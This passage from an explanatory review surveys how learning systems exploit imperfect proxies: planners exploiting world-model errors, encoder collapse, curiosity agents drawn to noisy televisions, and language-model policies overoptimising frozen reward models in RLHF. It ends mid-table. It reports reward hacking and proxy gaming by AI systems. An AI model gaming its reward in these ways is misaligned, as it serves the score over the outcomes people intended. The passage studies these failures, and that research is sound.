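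On a task where a simulated dog has to run, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. But in a separate test of trained agents, removing the penalty made little difference on most of the tasks. Without it, average reward for making a humanoid run fell from 531 to 524 and success at pressing a button rose from 67% to 100%, though each result came from only three training runs. Adding the penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing planner, reduced its performance in all three groups of tasks. The penalty mattered more when Spieler and Behnke also used their planner during training.

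### When the simulation reverses a ranking

A planner can tolerate wrong values as long as the better policy still ranks higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation as a reversal in the ranking of two policies. It adapts the formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In the table, a transition model is a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action.

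| | Reward hacking | Model exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The transition model | The reward function |
| What differs | The reward functions, R and R′ | The transition models, T and T′ |
| What makes the pair hackable or exploitable | Some policy π beats another, π′, under R and loses to it under R′ | Some policy π beats another, π′, under T and loses to it under T′ |

Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

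The definition is strict because it counts any two policies that swap rank, regardless of whether training would ever find them or how much worse the result would be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats it as the canonical definition but calls it "particularly strict".

An example based on a construction from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how a modest error can reverse a ranking. A machine earns 1 point on every step until it breaks, after which it earns nothing. On each step, the agent must press one of the machine's two buttons. In reality, the left button is safe and the right button has a 10% chance of breaking the machine. The learned model swaps the two buttons' effects.

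With γ = 0.9, always pressing the safe button is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Always pressing the risky one is worth V, where V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 5.26.

| Policy | Real value | Value in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 10 | 5.26 |
| Always press right | 5.26 | 10 |

The planner chooses the right button, which it predicts will earn 10 points, but it earns 5.26 on average, even though the model's one-step predictions are wrong by only 10 percentage points. If γ is 0.99, the same error leads the planner to predict 100 points and earn about 9.2 on average.

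### Why exploitation is hard to rule out

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost any error makes a reversal possible if the agent has enough policies to choose from. The set of policies has to include at least one policy together with every slight adjustment to its action probabilities. The theorem then covers any two transition models that don't rank all the policies identically, as long as each model makes some policies better than others.

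The proof compares the directions in which a small change to a policy increases its value fastest under each transition model. If the directions differ at some policy, a small step can raise its value under one model and lower it under the other, so the models rank the policies before and after the step in opposite orders. If the directions match at every policy in a small region, they must match everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour elsewhere. The two models would then rank every policy the same way, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that they don't.

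Considering only good policies doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem still applies to the set of all nearly optimal policies. It also applies to the set of all nearly deterministic ones. However, it doesn't imply that the reversals are large, and a reversal between two almost equally good policies would do little harm.

The definition also leaves out some useless simulations. If every policy earns the same score in a simulation, there is no ranking to reverse. The Doom simulation at a temperature of 0.10 came close to this. Its score no longer tracked real performance, mainly because the simulation had no fireballs, and the agent didn't need to exploit anything.

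Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose that policy π is better in the real environment and policy π′ is better in the learned model. We can keep the real environment and define a new reward that scores each action in each state by how much more often π′ takes it there than π does. Then π′ gets more of the new reward and π gets more of the original, so the two rewards are hackable. This construction is of limited use because defining the new reward requires already knowing which two policies the model ranks in the wrong order.

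The reverse isn't true. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for pressing left and another gives 1 point for pressing right. The rewards are hackable because switching between them reverses the ranking of "always left" and "always right". But under either reward, a policy's score doesn't depend on how the world responds to the buttons, so a mistake about the world cannot reverse the ranking.

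Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any finite set of policies, there is a useful proxy reward that ranks them differently from the true reward but never reverses a pair. It may treat two unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for transition models. One policy earns 1 point on every step, another earns nothing, and a third earns points in only one of two states. The third policy falls between the other two under any transition model, so every model ranks the three in the same order.

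No model in this example can change the ranking, so none can change it without causing a reversal. This rules out a general guarantee, but the example is an odd illustration of danger because an inaccurate model would do no harm here. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a safe approximate model for a finite set of policies.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a more practical guarantee by ignoring small reversals. It calls a model ε-exploitable if two policies change places and the gap between them is larger than ε both in reality and in the model. The two gaps then add up to more than 2ε. That is possible only if the model misjudges at least one of the policies by more than ε, and the simulation lemma limits how far it can misjudge either. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives

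H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model is not ε-exploitable. For a designer who can tolerate reversals of up to 1 point, a worst one-step error of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Extending that horizon about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires reducing the worst error a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

That standard is hard to meet because δ is the worst error in any situation. If a network is completely wrong about even one situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon in this example falls to 2 steps. Networks trained on limited data probably make many such mistakes, so the formula will rarely justify long-range planning with an actual world model.

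Exceeding the safe horizon doesn't guarantee a large reversal. The paper compares several pairs of transition models in a world with three states. One pair has a worst error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66 points, while another has a smaller worst error, 0.64, but a reversal of 4.35 points. The theoretical limits are 8.79 and 8.52. A more accurate model can therefore be more exploitable, depending on which policies its errors favour.

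### Random and systematic errors in reward

So far the agent has known the correct reward function, but many agents also have to learn it. Timor and colleagues examine how errors in a learned reward affect REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. If the errors average zero and are drawn afresh on each step, independently of what the agent has done, the average gradient is the same as with the correct rewards. The errors make individual gradients less reliable, but doubling the number of rollouts averaged halves the upper bound on the extra variance.

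Because the noise is fresh in each rollout, an action that gets a lucky score in one gains no advantage from it in the next. In the earlier best-of-100 example, by contrast, each candidate keeps its error.

Systematic errors in a reward model don't average out. If the model consistently overrates some kind of behaviour, training shifts the agent towards that behaviour, and more rollouts only make the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise. A fixed reward network makes mostly systematic errors, because it repeats the same error whenever it receives the same input. The theorem about random noise also assumes that the rollouts take place in the real environment, so it doesn't cover errors in a simulation.

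Learning to predict the next state may be harder than learning to predict reward. In an artificial control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data reduced the error in predicted rewards by about 89%, but the error in predicted next states by only about 22%. They expect the exact difference to depend on the task and the networks.

### Comparing predicted and actual returns

A developer can look for model exploitation by running a policy in the real environment and comparing its return with the model's prediction. At a temperature of 0.10, the Doom agent scored 2,086 in the learned model but 193 in the actual game. Testing the world model's accuracy on recorded data is a poor substitute, because the agent may seek out situations that the recordings don't contain. Prediction errors can also look small if the model's internal codes for different situations have become nearly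 identical.

Dream-MPC is a counterexample. Spieler and Behnke compared its predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright, using 30 test episodes from three training runs. They describe the differences as "quite small", even though the planner adjusts actions to increase the predicted return. They suggest this is because the planner looks only 15 steps ahead and makes a new plan after every step, so it can correct for earlier errors. They checked only one task this way and acknowledge that the model may be less accurate on others.

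For the running dog, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 overestimated its future reward early in training and underestimated it by the end. Underestimates can also be a problem, because a planner may reject a good policy that its model undervalues. When they trained TD-MPC2 without its planner, its value estimates were close to the returns it actually achieved, but it performed poorly. When they then gave it episodes from a much better policy, it greatly underestimated their value and predicted almost the same return for all of them.

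A small gap between predicted and actual returns means only that the model is accurate about the policies tested. To find out whether the model also leads the planner to reject better ones, a developer has to test policies the planner did not choose. A large gap isn't always harmful, because a model that overestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

### Repairing the simulation

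If a test shows that the agent is exploiting the model's errors, developers can collect more real data where the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed doing this repeatedly for harder tasks, with the agent exploring the real environment and the model learning from the data the agent collects. But collecting data about near-accidents can be dangerous in settings such as driving.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people to compare two imagined events and choose the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because someone judging success might prefer an agent that reaches the end of a maze by walking through a wall. Training then adjusts the world model to make the chosen event more likely. In their formula, the probability that a person prefers event A to event B is

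P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)])

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to an event. Their method, RENEW, concentrates these questions on situations where an ensemble of world models disagrees.

In mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, 1,600 comparisons targeted by RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. Comparisons in randomly chosen situations raised it to only 93.2%. On the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the original model, while random comparisons made it worse. Each comparison provides little information, though. A model trained from scratch on untargeted comparisons needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

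These results are far from showing that people can repair a realistic simulation. A program that knew the correct answers made all the comparisons, and the environments were simple games and control tasks. The experiments measured prediction accuracy and ensemble disagreement, not whether agents trained in the repaired models performed better. Given the theory of exploitation, the few remaining errors could still matter.

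World models that generate video have similar weaknesses on a larger scale. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite 2025 research in which video models imitated particular training examples instead of learning general physical laws. A 2026 study found that even large models let objects pass through solid surfaces or vanish between frames. In a benchmark with 67,000 human judgments, such errors were common and people could reliably spot them. These studies assess how realistic the videos are, but they don't measure how often an agent trained inside such a model would exploit its mistakes.

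*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that robot controllers trained in simulation routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics. World models have still become useful for control. Timor and colleagues cite Dreamer 3, which learned a wide range of control tasks with the same settings, and Dreamer 4, which extended the approach to long tasks learned from recorded data. Spieler and Behnke's robots also performed well, but their "actual" returns came from a conventional physics simulator, so a small gap there would not guarantee a small gap on a physical robot.

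## Systems scored on their own predictions

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder to reconstruct each frame of Doom from its code, so the code had to keep information about the frame. Many newer world models skip reconstruction and train the encoder together with the network that predicts its codes. This avoids using capacity on irrelevant detail, but it also lets the encoder reduce the prediction error by making its codes easier to predict. Curiosity rewards can fail in the opposite way, because an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep collecting reward by watching something unpredictable.

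### When every input gets the same code

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a world model of this newer type, known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA. An encoder turns an observation x into a code, which is a list of numbers. A predictor then uses that code and the agent's action a to predict the code of the next observation, x′. The latent prediction loss is the average squared error:

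L = average of ‖pred(enc(x), a) − enc(x′)‖²

The observations come from outside the system, but the encoder produces both the starting code and the target. If the encoder gives every observation the same code, the predictor can always output that code and the loss is zero. Maes and colleagues note that training on this loss alone leads to this failure, called representation collapse.

Image encoders have the same problem. They are usually trained to give the same code to two views of each picture, such as different crops. Suppose there are only two inputs, A with views 0.9 and 1.1, and B with views −0.9 and −1.1. The encoder multiplies each view by a single parameter, w. For either input, the loss is (1.1w − 0.9w)², or 0.04w².

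| w | Loss | Distance between the average codes of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.92. If w starts at 1, the average codes of A and B are less than 0.0005 apart after 100 steps. The loss improves at every step, but the codes become useless for telling A from B.

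Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, produced the same failure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their method, SimSiam, has a loss that reaches its minimum of −1 when the predicted and target codes point in the same direction. To test the encoder, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its codes using the category labels. The encoder never trained on those labels, so the classifier's accuracy was an outside check. Accuracy was 67.7% with SimSiam's safeguards in place. When Chen and He removed one safeguard, the loss quickly fell to −1, a better score than the working encoder's, but the spread of the codes fell to zero and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

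### Slow targets and stopped gradients

The safeguard they removed was the stop-gradient, which treats the target code as a constant, so each update moves the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. The two views then swap roles.

A stop-gradient alone doesn't prevent collapse. In the two-input example, w still shrinks by 4% per step, instead of 8%. SimSiam also needs a predictor, a small network that transforms one view's code before the comparison. Without the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%.

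BYOL, a slightly earlier method, uses a predictor and a second network that supplies the targets. After each step, the target network's parameters move a small fraction of the way (initially 0.4%) towards the main network's. The idea came from an experiment that Grill, Strub and colleagues describe in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020). A randomly initialised network gave codes with only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but another network trained to predict those codes reached 18.8%. BYOL in effect repeats this process with a gradually improving target, and reached 74.3%.

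Grill and colleagues acknowledged that collapsed solutions still exist for BYOL, although their training runs didn't end in one. Their suggested explanation assumes the predictor is always as good as possible. The loss is then the variation in the target codes that the main network's codes can't explain. The main network can't reduce this loss by discarding information, so training doesn't push it towards collapse while the targets still vary. A slowly changing target helps because it gives the predictor time to keep up.

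Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analysed these methods in simplified linear networks. Once the encoder and predictor are in balance, a single number p describes the predictor's strength along each direction of the codes, and the encoder's strength is proportional to it. With a stop-gradient and no separate target network, p changes at the rate

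dp/dt = p²[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp

where σ² is the variance between views of the same input and η is the weight decay, a steady pull on the parameters towards zero. If σ² is 0.25 and η is 0.1, p grows to about 0.68 if it starts above 0.12, but shrinks to zero if it starts below. If η is above 0.2, it always shrinks to zero. So the safeguards make a useful solution stable, but they leave the collapsed one in place.

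In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with fewer assumptions. They proved that linear networks always collapse without a stop-gradient or a slow target. They also showed that, in general, training with either safeguard doesn't minimise the original loss or any other smooth function. A run that avoids collapse may therefore have a worse loss than one that collapses. In a handwritten-digit experiment in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), a stop-gradient kept the codes for different digits apart, and the loss levelled off well above the very low values it reached without one.

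*Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) found that small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse even with these safeguards. The safeguards are still used at large scale, and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) combines a stop-gradient with a slowly updated target to train on more than a million hours of video.

### Penalising a loss of spread

A more direct approach is to add a penalty when the codes become too similar. *VICReg* (2021) has a loss with three parts:

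L = λ₁ · (difference between views) + λ₂ · (lack of spread) + λ₃ · (overlap)

The second part penalises each number in the code by how far its standard deviation falls below 1. In the two-input example, adding this penalty with a weight of 1 makes w settle at about 1, where the codes of A and B are 2 apart and the prediction loss is about 0.04. The third part penalises correlations between the numbers in a code. Without it, the encoder could avoid the second penalty by copying one useful number into every position.

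In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that constraining only a few statistics still allows degenerate codes. Their method pushes the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same width in every direction. They prove that this shape minimises the worst-case error when the codes' future use is unknown.

Testing the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so LeJEPA projects the codes onto many random directions. Its penalty, SIGReg, is the average mismatch between each set of projected values and a standard bell curve. If the projections match in every direction, the whole cloud must have the right shape. The full loss is

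L = (1 − λ) · (prediction loss) + λ · SIGReg

With this penalty, Balestriero and LeCun could remove the predictor, the stop-gradient and the slow target without causing collapse. The loss also became a better guide to accuracy. Across many training runs, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85% in magnitude, or nearly 99% after an adjustment for λ. They propose using the loss to choose between models without labels, though they needed labels to show that this works.

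### Partial collapse and effective rank

An encoder can also collapse partially. Its codes may contain 64 numbers but vary in only a few independent directions, so much of their capacity is wasted. *RankMe* (2022) measures this with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the codes' total spread that lies along direction k. If a four-number code spreads equally in all four directions, its effective rank is 4. If 97% lies in one direction and 1% in each of the others, the effective rank is about 1.18, although an ordinary count of dimensions still gives 4.

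RankMe found that effective rank, which can be calculated without labels, is a good predictor of an encoder's accuracy on new datasets. But effective rank is still an internal score, and codes made of random noise would score very high on it despite being useless.

A penalty on the codes' shape can also miss partial collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) created batches of 256 codes that filled only some of their 64 dimensions, then adjusted the codes to minimise SIGReg. SIGReg's statistical test accepted every batch that filled 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled 32. Even a batch drawn from a perfect bell-shaped cloud looks slightly wider in some directions by chance, and in small batches this noise hides the missing dimensions. The test detected the 48-dimensional codes when the batch size was 1,024, but adding more random directions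 didn't help.

Das and Chaudhari built those batches to fool the test, but also found that the effective dimension of LeJEPA's codes stayed well below the maximum throughout ordinary training. They argue that a perfectly even spread is the wrong target, because encoders tend to give ambiguous images shorter codes, and the length carries useful information. Their alternative penalty controls the lengths and directions of codes separately and lets the two be related. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

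### Varied codes that leave out what matters

In late 2026, several papers on world models described a failure that no measure of spread can rule out. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls it static collapse. The encoder records the background of a scene, which is easy to predict because it doesn't change during an episode. Backgrounds differ between episodes, so the codes still have plenty of spread, but they contain little about the objects the agent has to move.

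Chen and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, which uses SIGReg, on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. They gave each episode a random background photograph and changed nothing else. Planning success fell from 74% to 52%, and the model's codes clustered by background instead of by the position of the arm and cube.

Their remedy compares the predicted change in the code with the changes to other frames from the same episode. These frames share a background, so the encoder has to represent what moved. Success rose to 78% on the altered task, and from 14% to 54% on a separate benchmark with more cluttered scenes.

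Planners often choose actions by measuring the distance between a predicted code and the goal's code, but *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that preventing collapse doesn't make those distances meaningful. In its tests, VICReg, LeWorldModel and a slow target all avoided collapse but mixed the codes of tipped and upright cups. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) similarly argues that most safeguards protect overall statistics and can miss a selective loss of information about cause and effect.

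Another solution is to require that the agent's actions can be inferred from the codes. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains its model to recover each action from the codes before and after it. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) trains its model to pick the correct action from a set of alternatives. An encoder that produces the same code for every input can do this no better than chance. Recorded actions are external feedback, but they provide little information about parts of the world that the agent's actions don't affect.

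### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards address a different problem. If an agent earns a reward only when it leaves a maze, random movement may never bring it to the exit, so it has nothing to learn from. A curiosity reward pays it for reaching situations that it cannot yet predict:

reward = ‖predicted code − actual code‖²

The predictor keeps training to reduce this error, so familiar places gradually stop paying and the agent moves on.

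Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with only this reward in simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the games' scores as an outside check and hid the signal that a game had ended. Agents that predicted codes trained to reveal their actions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents that predicted codes from a fixed random network. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels.

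Burda and colleagues suggest curiosity works because game designers reward players for reaching new places. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting more bricks creates less familiar patterns, while losing returns the agent to a familiar starting position. But in some games, including *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

Curiosity fails more seriously when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a television shows a 0 or a 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. In a corridor that the agent has learned perfectly, the error is zero. The agent therefore always gets more reward from the television than from the corridor, even though it learns nothing by watching. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking.

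Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received 1 point for reaching it. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. These agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so the result may not hold for agents driven by curiosity alone.

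Encodings that reveal which action the agent took are supposed to filter out irrelevant noise, but they didn't solve this problem because the agent controlled the television. Burda and colleagues didn't observe the problem in their ordinary games, which may be why curiosity had looked so reliable.

### Rewards for novelty and learning progress

Random network distillation, another method from 2018, removes the need to predict what happens next. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for each observation. The reward is

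‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

where f is the fixed network and g is the one that learns. The same image always produces the same output from f, so a television that switches randomly between two images soon stops paying. If it shows endless new patterns of static, though, it may remain novel for a long time.

An older solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the reduction in prediction error instead of the error itself. On the random television, the expected error is 0.25 both before and after training, so the average reward is zero. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting incentive to use the delusion box for the same reason.

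Measuring progress is harder in practice, because a lucky or unlucky observation can look like a change in the model. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate the previous model's average error in each situation:

reward = (expected log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

They prove that, under certain assumptions about noise, a reward of this form is zero only when the model has learned nothing. In experiments with added noise, their agent explored more of a 3D maze than earlier methods did and scored higher on Atari games.

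*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a simpler reward than its own, Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward, on a grid of 900 cells that each show 200 pixels. Half the cells always show the same pattern. The other half show new random pixels on every visit, so predictions for them have an unavoidable error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent using Schmidhuber's reward still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, so it had learned almost nothing about them. The paper's own method rewards reductions in the model's cumulative prediction error.

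### Curiosity rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning can make a language model's answers increasingly alike, so in 2025 researchers began adapting curiosity rewards to encourage variety. These rewards can recreate the noisy-television problem, in which a system earns reward from unpredictable noise, because the model itself generates the text it is rewarded for predicting poorly.

*CDE* (2025) gives a bonus to answers to which the model assigned low probability. To avoid rewarding strange but inaccurate text, it caps the bonus at a fraction of the original task reward, so an answer with a task reward of zero gets no bonus. The method also reduces the weight of the bonus as training continues.

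*Count Counts* (2025) rewards lines of reasoning that the model has rarely tried. Long texts seldom repeat exactly, so a small network estimates how often the model has produced similar reasoning. The network learns to predict random coin flips, with a new set drawn each time the model produces a piece of reasoning. The flips for similar reasoning average out over many repetitions, so a prediction close to zero indicates familiar reasoning. The method adds this novelty bonus to a task reward that still favours correct answers.

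*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses no task reward. It combines a curiosity bonus for improbable reasoning steps with a reward for consistency between the model's own attempts. A penalty based on KL divergence stops a few extremely unlikely tokens (words or parts of words) from dominating the bonus. This reduces the reward for gibberish, but neither part of the reward measures whether the final answer is right.

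## Optimising a fixed model of human preferences

Unlike curiosity rewards, which involve no human judgement, reinforcement learning from human feedback starts by training a reward model on many human judgements. Once engineers freeze that model, the policy can keep raising its score without anyone reading more answers.

### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, engineers take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number r, and adjust its parameters until the formula

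P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)])

fits the annotators' choices between pairs of answers as closely as possible. An answer that scores 1 point more than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points more should win 95%.

The comparisons cover the kinds of answers that existed when the annotators did their work. As training changes the policy, it produces new kinds of answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop adding information.

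The two common ways to optimise against the frozen score are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters, whereas reinforcement learning changes them.

### How true reward rises and falls

Asking people to judge quality throughout training is expensive. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies. They could check the gold model's score at any point during optimisation.

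The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit declines. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

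Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. The table uses made-up coefficients, with α = 1 in both cases.

| | Best-of-n, β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward peaks at | d = 2, KL = 4 | d = 2.72, KL = 7.4 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Gains are gone at | d = 4, KL = 16 | d = 7.39, KL = 54.6 |

Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses all its gains at 4 times the KL divergence at which they peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so in this example the gains peak at about 147 samples and run out at about 24 million, which few developers would draw. Reinforcement learning has no similar limit, because each update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

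Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, with a lower β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without improving the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. The researchers warned that the result for the KL penalty might depend on their training settings.

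Fresh labels should help more. Suppose developers split the journey into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

In the reinforcement learning example, reaching d = 7.39 in one stage gives no net gain, while reaching it in four stages would give a gain of about 5.1. The formula must fail for large enough k, and the paper did not test it.

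The gold model is also only a stand-in for human preferences. Comparing a proxy with it shows how the proxy differs from the source of its labels, but not how well those labels reflect what people want. An answer that fools human annotators could score well on both models.

Direct preference methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

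### Measurements from 2026

The 2022 experiments left open how much a larger set of comparisons helps. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt.

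Their theory treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. The policy therefore can't expect to do better than the best of those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL limit by only about 2.3 nats.

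In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(ln M) fit clearly better than ln M only for the two larger proxies. The pattern held, though less closely, when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train a policy, and they leave both to future work.

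### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to answers on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

A policy can behave normally almost all the time but, with probability 10/t, give an answer that scores above a very high threshold t. This raises its average reward by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the original policy depends on how rare such answers originally were. In the table, the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ for the light one.

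| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

If the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase in reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. If real quality has a light tail, it barely changes in a policy this close to the original, even though reward can grow without limit.

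The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. According to the paper, reward and KL divergence are likely to grow together in most runs, so training can still produce real improvement. Capping the reward also rules out the exploit, but it can distort the objective when extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading agent's losses.

Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, seemed to have light tails. The scores that the larger model gave to 16,000 ordinary samples looked approximately normal. A search for adversarial text found higher scores, but only for text the policy was extremely unlikely to write. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

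This makes the falling curves from 2022 harder to explain. The paper also proves that loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. According to the paper, the most likely explanation for the falling curves is that the errors depend on quality.

In an example from the paper, a slight dependence of the proxy's error on quality is enough to stop quality from rising without limit. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds a random error with standard deviation 2 to answers whose quality is between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre answer, because an error of 10 is five standard deviations from the mean and a true quality of 10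 is ten. The average quality of the answers that reach a required score stays below 1, however high that score is.

### Does optimising a proxy always end badly?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a condition under which it does. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, each has a lowest possible value, and limited resources force trade-offs. Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but measure only the first two.

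If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its lowest value, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

This isn't always harmful, so the main theorem adds a condition called compactness. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with a true utility of at least u is closed and bounded when the attributes' minimum values are ignored. This means no attribute can be reduced forever while utility stays above u. The condition holds exactly when fully optimising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any level, as long as some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

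In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In one of his examples, states have two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The last row of the table extends the example by letting y fall further.

| Starting state (x, y) | Lowest possible y | Final state | Utility before | Utility after |
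|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 6 | 4.25 |
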